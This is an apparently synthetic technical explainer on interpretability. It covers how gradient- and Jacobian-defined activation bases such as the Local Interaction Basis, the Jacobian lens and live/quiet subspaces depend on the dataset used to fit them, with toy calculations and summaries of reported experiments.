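# How Gradient- and Jacobian-Defined Activation Bases Depend on the Input Distribution

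## What is a gradient-defined basis, and where does data enter it?

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a given layer for a given input is the *activation* at that layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that researchers still study, the activation passed from block to block has 768 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Interpretability researchers use activations to work out what a trained network computes, but a single entry often has no clear meaning. A concept may correspond instead to a *direction*, a fixed set of proportions in which many entries change together. A *basis* is a set of directions that replace the original entries as coordinates for the activation.

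A *gradient-defined basis* consists of the directions along which a small change in the activation has the largest effect on later layers. Derivatives measure these effects, but they differ from input to input, so researchers average them over a collection of inputs. The choice of inputs therefore has some influence on the directions. The size of that influence matters to anyone who fits a basis on ordinary text and then uses it to study unusual behaviour.

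### A network small enough to compute by hand

Suppose one layer holds an activation of three numbers, $h=(h_1,h_2,h_3)$, and the next layer computes two numbers from it:

$$y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1),\qquad y_2=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-5).$$

ReLU, a standard nonlinearity, keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The *Jacobian* at a given input is the matrix of first derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which $y_i$ changes as $h_j$ changes and the other entries of $h$ stay fixed. Here it has two rows and three columns. When the later quantity is a single number, the Jacobian has one row, called the *gradient*.

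Three inputs, A, B and C, give these values:

| Input | Activation | Effect of $h_1$ on $y_1$ | Effect of $h_2$ on $y_2$ | All other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 40) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−1, 0, −40) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−1, 6, 40) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

At A, a small change in $h_1$ changes $y_1$ by the same amount. At B, the same change has no effect, because $h_1$ is negative and ReLU outputs zero either way. The second entry affects the output only at C, where it exceeds 5. The network therefore has three different Jacobians at these inputs, even though its weights are fixed. A purely linear network would have the same Jacobian at every input, the product of its weight matrices, which could be computed without data.

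### Why rank directions by their effect

The older choice is principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by how widely the activations spread along them. In the toy network, $h_3$ ranges from −40 to 40 while the other entries barely vary, so PCA's leading direction would lie almost exactly along $h_3$, even though neither output depends on it. Keeping only the top principal component would therefore discard nearly everything that affects the outputs.

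Real models show a less extreme version of this. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after the third block, yet keeping only those two ruins the model's predictions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-2's final layer, where keeping only the 32 leading principal components raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29.3 to 269. Pushing the activation along the top 8 components moved the output one-fifth as much as pushing it along random directions, while directions chosen because the output is sensitive to them moved it strongly.

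Two features can play the same role in a model's computation but account for very different shares of the activation variance, so variance can be a misleading guide to a feature's role. *Representation biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model had to classify inputs by an easy feature and by a hard one, with the same kind of final step for each. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. The top principal components separated inputs cleanly by the easy feature and showed no clear sign of the hard one.

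A direction's effect is always an effect on some particular later quantity, however, so a direction that barely affects one output may strongly affect another. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a network that estimates the direction a neutrino came from. They found a feature in its activations that marks bright, clean detector events. Erasing the feature changed the error of the direction estimate by 0.034 degrees, whereas replacing the whole activation with its average moves the estimate by 56 degrees. They then trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of the error, and erasing the same feature raised that prediction by roughly a third.

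There is also some evidence against relying on sensitivity alone. *Variance Is Not Importance* treats a dimension's importance as its variance multiplied by its sensitivity, and finds that sensitivity, averaged over tokens, is about the same across all 768 dimensions. Ranking single dimensions by sensitivity would therefore do little to separate them, but sensitivity could still be strongly concentrated along some mixture of them. For example, if an output depended only on the sum of all entries, every entry would have the same sensitivity and a single direction would carry the whole effect. The product formula also implies that a direction with a large potential effect is unimportant if activations never move along it. *The Local Interaction Basis* (LIB; Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) uses both variance and sensitivity. It first drops directions with almost no variance, then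 drops those that do vary but have no influence on later layers.

### Two ways to average

Every input has its own Jacobian, so a single basis for all inputs is a compromise. Bushnaq and colleagues note that in LIB, a basis built from a single data point always gives the sparsest interactions between layers for that point. They describe their basis for the whole dataset as a guess at the best one. The reason to accept this compromise is that, according to *U-Space* (2026), a Jacobian for one prompt reflects the context of that prompt as well as any general structure in the model.

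The inputs over which the average runs are the *fitting dataset*. Write $J(x)$ for the Jacobian at input $x$, and let the dataset hold $n$ inputs. The *mean Jacobian* averages the matrices entry by entry:

$$\bar J=\frac1n\sum_{x}J(x).$$

The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses to find out what a direction disposes a model to say, rests on this average, taken over prompts and token positions. The *sensitivity matrix* multiplies each Jacobian by its own transpose before averaging:

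$$S=\frac1n\sum_{x}J(x)^{\top}J(x).$$

For a unit vector $v$, $v^{\top}Sv$ is the dataset average of $\|J(x)v\|^2$, the squared size of the response to a small step along $v$.

The two averages can disagree completely. Let the activation be one number $h$ and let the next layer compute its absolute value. At an input where $h=1$ the slope is +1, and at an input where $h=-1$ it is −1. Over these two inputs the mean Jacobian is $(1-1)/2=0$ and the sensitivity matrix is $(1+1)/2=1$. Going by the mean, an analyst would discard $h$, although the output depends on $h$ at both inputs. The sensitivity matrix keeps it, at the price of forgetting the sign: it would also equal 1 if the slope were +1 both times. In general the mean square is the square of the mean plus the variance, and the same holds for matrices:

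$$S=\bar J^{\top}\bar J+\frac1n\sum_x (J(x)-\bar J)^{\top}(J(x)-\bar J).$$

The mean Jacobian retains whatever effect is consistent across the dataset. The sensitivity matrix adds the inconsistent part to it.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, construct a version with two directions. A step along the first always produces a response of strength $s$. A step along the second produces an equally strong response, but its sign flips at random from context to context. These opposite signs cancel in the mean Jacobian, leaving only the first direction, whereas both would score $s^2$ in the sensitivity matrix. The construction doesn't fix how much the activations vary along each direction, so the first can account for nearly all of their variance or almost none. They warn more generally that an average Jacobian "has no reason to behave like any of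 its elements".

### From a matrix to a list of directions

The eigenvectors or singular vectors of a matrix give a ranked list of directions. The top eigenvector of the sensitivity matrix $S$ is the direction with the largest mean squared effect, and its eigenvalue is the size of that effect. Each later eigenvector has the largest effect among directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. The mean Jacobian is generally not symmetric, so its directions come from a singular value decomposition. Its right singular vectors are directions in the earlier layer, ranked by how much the mean Jacobian stretches them. The singular values are the stretch factors, and the left singular vectors are the directions in the later layer that the right singular vectors map to. The two constructions are closely related, since the eigenvectors of $S$ are also the right singular vectors of the tall matrix formed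 by stacking all the Jacobians of the fitting dataset.

The toy network's matrices are already diagonal, so no decomposition is needed. With A and B as the fitting dataset, the diagonal entries of $S$ are ½ for $h_1$ and zero for $h_2$ and $h_3$, so the basis consists of $h_1$ alone. Adding C changes the entries to ⅓ for $h_1$ and 4/3 for $h_2$, so $h_2$ enters the basis and ranks first. It also ranks first in the mean Jacobian, where the entries become ⅓ for $h_1$ and ⅔ for $h_2$. Only the entry for $h_3$ is zero for every dataset.

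C has such a large influence partly because squaring gives more weight to inputs at which the network responds strongly. For example, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues computed the sensitivity matrix for the neutrino model's direction estimate over 8,000 events and found that one direction held 98% of the total sensitivity on a separate set of events. For the median event, however, that direction explained 0% of the event's own sensitivity. Most events had nearly degenerate Jacobians, and the total came from a minority to which the model responded strongly. A leading eigenvector can therefore summarise a dataset well even when it describes a typical input poorly.

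Analysts usually keep the leading directions and drop the rest, at a cut-off they choose. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) worked with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model whose activations have 2,304 entries. They kept 1,536 singular directions of the mean Jacobian as "live" and set aside the other 768 as "quiet". They add that quiet directions may still matter in some contexts.

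### The distribution inside the formula

Engineers had built the same object earlier, to find out which combinations of inputs matter in an expensive simulation. Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, define it for a function $f$ with a single output:

$$C=\int \nabla f\,(\nabla f)^{\top}\rho\,dx.$$

Here $\rho$ is a probability density over inputs. Constantine and Gleich estimate $C$ by drawing samples from $\rho$, computing the gradient at each and averaging the products, then take the eigenvectors of the result. Sensitivity matrices are still computed this way today. Because the density is inside the integral, the same $f$ can have different eigenvectors under a different density, so Constantine and Gleich's description of the eigenvectors as properties of $f$ is right once $\rho$ is fixed. *A probabilistic framework for approximating functions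 in active subspaces* (2018) is more explicit, calling the phrase "on average" crucial because it means that a density weights the sensitivities. *TrIM* (2024), which applies the same matrix to regression, also states that its interpretation holds on average over the support of the inputs.

The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, however rarely. Constantine and Gleich take $\rho$ to be positive everywhere on the domain of interest and zero outside it. Inputs outside the support have no weight in the integral, so a direction that matters only for those inputs gets an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Inputs inside the support are weighted by their frequency, but a finite fitting dataset may contain none of the rare ones. An *off-distribution input* is one of a kind that is absent or nearly absent from the fitting dataset. An input can therefore be off-distribution even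 if it lies within the support of the distribution the dataset was drawn from. For a basis fitted on A and B, input C is off-distribution.

### Three roles for data

Data enters in three places. Training data shapes the weights, the fitting dataset determines the directions, and a further set of inputs supplies the activations to be described in terms of those directions. The three datasets are distinct in the work of Noroozi and colleagues. Google had trained Gemma on its own corpus. The researchers estimated the mean Jacobian from 1,000 prompts, each cut to 64 tokens. They then took activations from about 28.7 million tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, projected them onto the live directions, and trained a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into many rarely active features) on the result.

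Replacing the Pile with another corpus would have changed the activations but not the live directions. Different fitting prompts could have changed the directions without any change to the network, and different training data would have produced a different network with different Jacobians. *U-Space* describes its mean Jacobian as specific to one version of a model and independent of the tasks on which the method is later tested. That independence concerns the data to which the lens is later applied, and the "generic contexts" used to compute the average are still a fitting dataset.

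Confusing the training data with the dataset used to fit a basis can make the basis seem better justified than it is. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) asks whether directions along which activations never vary in the training data might still affect the output off-distribution. It argues that a network would usually ignore movement along these directions, because training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which pushes the weights attached to an unused direction towards zero. This is a reasonable argument about training data, but it doesn't carry over to a fitting dataset of 1,000 short prompts, at most 64,000 tokens. If the network used a direction in training that those prompts don't exercise, there is no reason to expect the weights attached to it to be small.

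A gradient-defined basis therefore depends on both the network and the dataset used to fit it, which raises three questions. How much, if at all, does fitting the basis on different data change the directions? Does the network use directions outside the basis on off-distribution inputs? And does a *weight-only basis*, computed from the weights without running the network on any input, avoid this dependence on data, given that the weights were learned from data?

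## How do the main methods turn gradients into directions?

All the methods below start from Jacobians collected over a fitting dataset but produce different kinds of directions. LIB replaces a layer's entries with a ranked list of no more directions than there were entries. The J-lens assigns a direction to every token in the model's vocabulary, without ranking them. LIB also uses the dataset for more than computing Jacobians.

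### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq and colleagues wanted coordinates in which each feature of one layer affects only a few features of the next. They build the basis backwards from the final layer, where they only centre the activations and rotate them to their principal components. At each earlier layer they take four steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation over the dataset, $\mu$.
2. Rotate to the principal components, drop those with almost no variance, and rescale the rest so that each has variance 1. Coordinates rescaled in this way are called *whitened*.
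3. At every data point, compute the gradient of each next-layer feature with respect to the whitened coordinates. Stack all these gradients as the rows of one tall matrix.
4. Rotate to the right singular vectors of that matrix, drop those with singular values near zero, and multiply each remaining coordinate by its singular value.

The whole transformation is

$$\hat h=\Lambda^{1/2}\,V\,D^{-1/2}\,U\,(h-\mu).$$

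The rows of $U$ are the principal components, and $D$ holds their variances. The rows of $V$ are the singular vectors from step 4, and $\Lambda$ holds the squared singular values divided by the number of data points. All five quantities come from averages over data, since $\mu$ is the mean activation, $U$ and $D$ come from the covariance of the activations, and $V$ and $\Lambda$ come from the averaged products of gradients. The weights affect the basis only through the activations and gradients they produce.

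Steps 3 and 4 diagonalise the sensitivity matrix $S$ in whitened coordinates, where it becomes $D^{1/2}U\,S\,U^{\top}D^{1/2}$. LIB therefore ranks directions by how far their typical variation moves the next layer, whereas ranking by $S$ alone uses the effect of a step of fixed length. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated entries with standard deviations 10 and 1, and the next layer computes $y_1=0.5h_1$ and $y_2=2h_2$. A unit step in $h_2$ has four times the effect of a unit step in $h_1$, so ranking by $S$ puts $h_2$ first. A typical variation in $h_1$ moves the next layer by 5, compared with 2 for $h_2$, so LIB puts $h_1$ first.

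LIB computes its bases from the last layer backward, so a dataset that changes the basis at one layer also changes the features whose gradients are used at earlier layers. The gradients at each layer are those of the next layer's LIB features, which step 4 has already scaled. A next-layer feature with little influence on later layers is therefore small and contributes little to these gradients.

In a transformer, an activation at one token position can affect the next layer at that position and all later ones, so the stack of gradients must cover every such pair of positions, which takes a lot of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues instead take the gradient of a sum over output positions, with a random sign of +1 or −1 on each. When the result is squared, the cross terms average to zero, so the estimate is correct on average. They used one random draw per sequence and found the resulting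 error small compared with the error from a finite dataset. They advise using any extra computation to process more data.

Even so, computing the gradients limited how much data they could use. For GPT-2 small, they estimated the principal components from 50,000 sequences (about 51 million tokens) of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They computed the Jacobians over only 500 sequences (512,000 tokens), which took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor. One of the basis's two rotations was therefore estimated from 100 times as much data as the other.

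### Gradients to the final layer, and the linear case

The idea behind LIB came from a question about weights. In their companion theory paper, Bushnaq and colleagues asked which weights of a network one could change without changing its outputs on the training data. For small changes, the answer lies in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the squared change in output. The derivative of an output with respect to one weight is a product of two factors: the activation that enters the weight, and the derivative of the output with respect to the sum that the weight feeds into. If the two factors vary independently over the dataset, and if layers can be treated separately, each layer's part of the Hessian splits into two averages:

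$$H\approx\Big[\frac1n\sum_x h(x)\,h(x)^{\top}\Big]\otimes\Big[\frac1n\sum_x J(x)^{\top}J(x)\Big].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of one matrix multiplies every entry of the other. Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the network's final output with respect to the sums that the weights feed into. A zero eigenvalue in either bracket gives directions in weight space along which the outputs don't change, to second order. This is the reason for combining principal components with Jacobians. Bushnaq and colleagues call the independence assumptions strong.

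This derivation leads to a variant of LIB that Bushnaq and colleagues call the global interaction basis, which uses gradients to the final layer instead of the next one. A direction that doesn't affect the next layer can't affect the output, but the two bases could still differ because later layers may cancel a direction's strong effect on the next layer. Bushnaq and colleagues found similar results on the two transformers where they tried both. In one small transformer, the final-layer variant needed 131 links between features across the attention layer and 82 across the following layer to keep its accuracy, while LIB needed 133 and 82. They preferred LIB because it took less computation.

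The theory paper proves exactly what LIB does in deep linear networks. Without nonlinearities, a layer's Jacobian is its weight matrix $W$ at every input, so LIB becomes a singular value decomposition of $W\,U^{\top}D^{1/2}$, the weight matrix in whitened coordinates. Each feature then affects exactly one feature of the next layer, and the features at every layer match the principal components of the network's output. In the two-entry example, the first LIB coordinate is $5\times h_1/10=0.5h_1=y_1$, and the second is $2h_2=y_2$.

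The result still depends on data, because $U$ and $D$ describe activations. If a different dataset gave $h_1$ a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, its typical effect would fall from 5 to 0.5, and LIB would rank $h_2$ first even though the Jacobian would be the same. LIB can therefore change with the dataset even in a network whose gradients never vary, unlike a basis computed from $S$ or $\bar J$ alone.

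### How LIB performed

Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with plain PCA on two kinds of small network and on two language models. They estimated the strength of each link between features in adjacent layers by taking the root mean square of its effect over the dataset, since positive and negative effects could cancel in a plain sum. They then deleted the weakest links and counted how many the network needed to keep its performance.

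The first small network was a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the network and fitted the basis on the same 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. They repeated this on five copies trained from different random seeds. LIB was better than PCA at leaving out features that nothing downstream used. A manual count in the middle layer found 3 such features in LIB and 14 in PCA over the five copies. LIB also needed fewer links than PCA across the attention layer in all five copies, but across the following layer in only three.

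LIB's features were not consistently easier to interpret than PCA's. Networks usually solve this task with waves of several frequencies, so a clean feature should contain one frequency. LIB and PCA had nearly equal numbers of clean features in four of the five copies. In the fifth, LIB had 13 and PCA had 5.

The second small network classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, with 47% to 48% accuracy. LIB needed fewer links than PCA at every layer and for every seed. It also isolated the distinction between animals and vehicles in a single direction at each layer, while PCA spread it over several. The final-layer direction alone scored 0.932 at separating animals from vehicles, compared with 0.946 for the full network, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Bushnaq and colleagues then set the coordinate along this direction to the average value for the image's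 true category. Accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

LIB did not work as well on language models as Bushnaq and colleagues had hoped. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions mostly encoded a token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. The other directions they examined were hard to interpret, about as hard as PCA's. With either basis, they could delete 80% to 95% of the links before the prediction loss rose by 0.1, a threshold they chose arbitrarily and considered large. LIB allowed slightly more deletions in some layers, but the results were noisy, and the remaining links formed no recognisable modules.

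LIB did somewhat better on TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. It gave sparser links than PCA in every attention layer and every multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, the part of a transformer block that processes each position separately. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the method may suit the smaller model better, or that the larger fitting dataset, with Jacobians from 10 million tokens, may have helped. They did not try a larger dataset on GPT-2, because a comparable improvement would still have left too many links for their purposes. Their experiments therefore don't show how much of the weak GPT-2 result was due to the fitting dataset.

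Their explanation is that LIB allows for too few features. A basis has at most one direction per entry of the activation, so LIB can find at most 768 features in a GPT-2 activation with 768 entries. Many researchers think that language models store more features than that by giving them overlapping directions and using only a few at a time, which is called *superposition*. In an online summary, Apollo Research, which developed LIB, calls the finding mostly negative and suggests that methods that allow for superposition may do better. A commenter agrees, and doubts that the cause was saturated attention, which can keep an influence from showing up in gradients. If superposition is the reason, a better-fitting dataset could have improved the LIB directions but couldn't have given each feature its own direction.

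### The general form: active subspaces and the average gradient outer product

The gradient steps of LIB, without the whitening and the backward recursion, are the technique that Constantine and Gleich studied for simulations that take a lot of computation. The *active subspace* is the span of the leading eigenvectors of their matrix, the average of $\nabla f\,(\nabla f)^{\top}$ over the input density $\rho$. An engineer can then study $f$ as a function of a few combinations of inputs and ignore the rest. The discarded eigenvalues measure how sensitive $f$ is to what is ignored, since their sum is the mean squared size, under $\rho$, of the gradient in the discarded directions.

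Machine-learning researchers usually call this matrix the *average gradient outer product* (AGOP), because the outer product of a vector with itself is $\nabla f\,(\nabla f)^{\top}$. A network layer has many outputs, $y_1,y_2,\dots$, and its Jacobian has one gradient per row, so

$$J^{\top}J=\sum_i \nabla y_i\,(\nabla y_i)^{\top}.$$

The sensitivity matrix is therefore the sum of the average gradient outer products of all the outputs.

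The directions depend on $\rho$ even for very simple functions. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12x_1^2+x_2$, whose gradient is $(x_1,1)$. The averaged matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\mathbb E[x_1^2] & \mathbb E[x_1]\\ \mathbb E[x_1] & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over $\rho$. Spreading $x_1$ evenly over three different ranges gives three different leading directions:

| Range of $x_1$ | $\mathbb E[x_1]$ | $\mathbb E[x_1^2]$ | Leading direction |
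|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 1/3 | (0, 1) |
| −3 to 3 | 0 | 3 | (1, 0) |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 4/3 | (0.76, 0.65) |

Widening the range swaps the order of the two directions. Shifting it off centre produces a new direction that mixes the two inputs.

In engineering, $\rho$ is an explicit part of the problem. If a wing may meet the air at any angle between 0 and 5 degrees, the engineer can state and justify that range. Nobody can write down a density over all the text a language model might receive, so interpretability researchers average over a sample of text instead. The sample plays the same mathematical role as $\rho$ but is easier to overlook, because papers often mention it only in a line of an appendix.

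### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens turns the mean Jacobian into directions using the model's vocabulary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find which words an activation disposes a model to say, now or later. They worked mainly with Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. A small change to it can alter the final-layer activation at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$, but not at earlier ones, because the model processes text from left to right. Each pair of positions in each prompt has its own Jacobian, and the lens averages them all:

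$$\bar J_\ell=\mathbb E_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The fitting dataset was 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. A prompt of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs in which $t'$ is $t$ or later, so the average covers about 8.3 million pairs. The two positions are the same in only 128 of each prompt's pairs, or 1.6%, so most of the terms in the average describe effects on later tokens. This suits the aim of finding what a model might eventually output.

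The definition uses the final layer as the target, but according to the paper's appendix, the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the penultimate layer because including the last block sometimes made the output noisier. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the last block is specialised for adjusting next-token predictions.

The model converts its final activation into a score for every token by normalising it and multiplying it by the *unembedding matrix*, which has one row $w_k$ for each token $k$. Leaving the normalisation aside, a small change $\delta$ at layer $\ell$ changes the score of token $k$, on average, by

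$$w_k^{\top}\bar J_\ell\,\delta=(\bar J_\ell^{\top}w_k)^{\top}\delta .$$

The vector $v_k=\bar J_\ell^{\top}w_k$ is the J-lens direction for token $k$. A small step along $v_k$ raises that token's average score more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

A small example shows how the directions differ from the rows of the unembedding matrix. Let activations have two entries, let the rows for "cat" and "dog" be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let

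$$\bar J_\ell=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The J-lens direction for "cat" at layer $\ell$ is then (1, 2), and the direction for "dog" is (0, 1). An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to earlier layers, which is equivalent to replacing $\bar J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. It would use (1, 0) for "cat" and miss the contribution of the second entry. The logit lens needs no fitting dataset, but Gurnee and colleagues found that its output becomes unintelligible at some earlier layers where the J-lens still gives sensible words.

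The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has entries, so the J-lens directions usually span the whole activation space, and projecting onto their span would remove nothing. Gurnee and colleagues instead describe an activation by a positively weighted combination of a few J-lens directions, typically at most 25. They call the set of all such combinations the *J-space*. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

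### Why the J-lens uses an average

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many contexts to separate a general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one prompt. For example, when a prompt asks how many legs a spider has, the activation that stands for "spider" also raises the score of "8". In a prompt about webs, the same activation might raise the score of "silk". Averaging should keep the link to the word "spider" and dilute the links to "8" and "silk".

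Since the token direction $v_k$ is a linear function of $\bar J_\ell$, it equals the average of the directions $J(x)^{\top}w_k$ from individual prompts. Opposite effects cancel in this average by design, although this is a drawback for anyone who wants every direction the network uses.

Single-prompt Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest and can dominate the mean. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tried taking the median of each entry and filtering out outliers. They tried other definitions of the gradient, such as one that holds the attention pattern fixed, and varied the size and type of the fitting dataset. The results were fairly consistent across gradient definitions and averaging methods, though the mean with the penultimate layer as target recovered concepts slightly better than the alternatives.

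### Do the J-lens directions have causal effects?

J-lens directions are defined so that a small step along one raises a token's score on average over the fitting dataset, but the model may not rely on that direction when it reasons. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the model. They measured how much of an activation lay along the J-lens directions for two words, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

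In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high in the J-lens at intermediate layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

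The swap could have worked only because the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by also swapping the answers at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the model was probably using the concept to compute the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether other directions that carry the same concept work equally well. They represented each concept by the model's average activation just before answering a request to talk about it, minus the average for other concepts. They split this vector into its J-space part, with a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and tried to replace its choice with another item. With all changes rescaled to the same size,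 the new item reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials with the J-lens directions, 59% with the J-space part, and 5% with the remainder, even though the remainder held most of the variance.

The remainder mattered more in multi-step reasoning. In 90 prompts with an unstated step, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates fixed, so much of the remainder's effect seems to have passed through the J-space at later layers.

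One set of tests swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that asked different things about it, such as a country's capital or language. The swap produced the correct answer for the new item in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which were weakly present in the J-lens before the swap.

Some tasks didn't depend on the J-lens directions. Swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one made the model say that a Spanish passage was in French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" ranked high in the J-lens during both tasks, so a direction can be active without causing the model's behaviour. The model must have carried the information it needed to write Spanish in some other way.

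Work on other models supports the causal claim. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed J-lens directions for 45 openly available language, vision and mixed models. For the language models, they mostly averaged over 256 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each. They summed over later positions, whereas Gurnee and colleagues average over them. If every pair of positions has equal weight, this difference changes only the length of the directions.

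Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation between the J-lens directions of two models on one set of words and tested it on others. They took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions from the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B, rotated it, and added it to the image activations of Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about pictures. When shown a photograph of a dog, Qwen3-VL then answered that it was an elephant. A direction averaged over text in one model can therefore have a predictable effect on how another model handles images, which would be surprising if J-lens directions reflected only accidents of the dataset used to fit them.

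### Live and quiet subspaces

The same mean Jacobian can also yield a ranked basis without any reference to tokens, as in the live and quiet directions of Noroozi and colleagues. Their target is the final block. With the leading $r$ right singular vectors as the columns of a matrix $V_{\text{live}}$, they keep only the live part of each activation:

$$h_{\text{live}}=V_{\text{live}}V_{\text{live}}^{\top}h .$$

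Unlike LIB, this procedure ignores how much the activations vary. It also discards part of the activation, which the J-lens does not do, and the part it discards depends on the fitting dataset and on $r$.

Noroozi and colleagues tested whether the live part holds most of the meaning, as hoped, by training simple classifiers on Gemma-2-2B to detect properties of a text, such as its topic or sentiment, from a few coordinates of the activation. On 36 tasks from the SAEBench benchmark, the live projection gave higher average accuracy than the full activation at both layers they tried and all four values of $r$, which ranged from 768 to 1,792. On a broader benchmark of 113 datasets, it was about equal at layer 12 and slightly better at layer 20. Removing the quiet directions seems to have made these properties easier to find in a few coordinates.

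However, removing the quiet directions made the model's predictions worse. Noroozi and colleagues replaced the activation with its live projection at $r=1{,}536$, which drops a third of the directions. They scored the prediction loss on a scale where 0 is the loss with the whole activation set to zero and 1 is the loss of the unmodified model. The live projection scored 0.95 at layer 12 and 0.92 at layer 20. When they passed the live part through a sparse autoencoder and added back the exact quiet part, the score was 0.99. The quiet directions therefore contribute to predictions even on ordinary text, although the mean Jacobian assigns them small effects.

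The mean Jacobian could miss this contribution because effects of opposite sign may cancel in the average, or because a direction may matter in only a few contexts. A derivative also may not predict the effect of a change as large as removing a whole component. Noroozi and colleagues add that a quiet direction may matter at intermediate layers.

The table sets out what each method averages, which layer its gradients lead to, and which data it used in the experiments described here.

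| Method | Averaged quantity | Target layer | Fitting dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIB on GPT-2 small | Activations and their covariance, then $J^{\top}J$ in whitened coordinates | Next layer | OpenWebText: 51 million tokens for activations, 512,000 for Jacobians |
| LIB, final-layer variant | The same | Final layer | Sums modulo 113; children's stories |
| Active subspaces and AGOP | $\nabla f\,(\nabla f)^{\top}$ | Output of $f$ | Samples from a chosen density, or the available data |
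| J-lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $J$, over prompts and pairs of positions | Penultimate layer by default | 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, similar to training text |
| J-lens on open language models | $J$, summed over later positions | Final layer | Mostly 256 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens |
| Live and quiet subspaces | $J$, over prompts and pairs of positions | Final layer | 1,000 prompts of up to 64 tokens |

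## What does the mathematics say happens when the dataset changes?

Suppose an analyst has fitted a basis on ordinary prose and then adds some computer code to the fitting dataset. Call the prose $P$, the code $Q$, and the share of code in the enlarged dataset $\varepsilon$. An average over the whole dataset is the weighted sum of the averages over its parts, so

$$\bar J_{\text{mix}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\bar J_P+\varepsilon\,\bar J_Q,\qquad S_{\text{mix}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,S_P+\varepsilon\,S_Q.$$

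An analyst who stores these matrices separately for prose and code can compute both averages for any mixture of the two without running the network again. The directions cannot be averaged in the same way, because eigenvectors and singular vectors are not linear functions of a matrix. LIB is more complicated because its whitening and its next-layer features also change with the dataset.

### How a rare gradient turns the basis

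Take a layer with two entries and a single later number that depends on them. On common inputs the gradient is (1, 0). On rare inputs it is 3 × (0.71, 0.71), which is three times as long and points 45 degrees away from the first axis. With a share $\varepsilon$ of rare inputs, the sensitivity matrix is

$$S=(1-\varepsilon)\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\varepsilon\begin{pmatrix}4.5&4.5\\4.5&4.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

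The angle $\theta$ between its leading eigenvector and the first axis satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{9\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The mean Jacobian here has one row, the mean gradient, so it gives only one direction. The table shows how far each method's leading direction is from the first axis.

| Share of rare inputs | Sensitivity matrix | Mean Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0° | 0° |
| 1% | 2.6° | 1.2° |
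| 10% | 22.5° | 10.8° |
| 50% | 41.8° | 34.2° |
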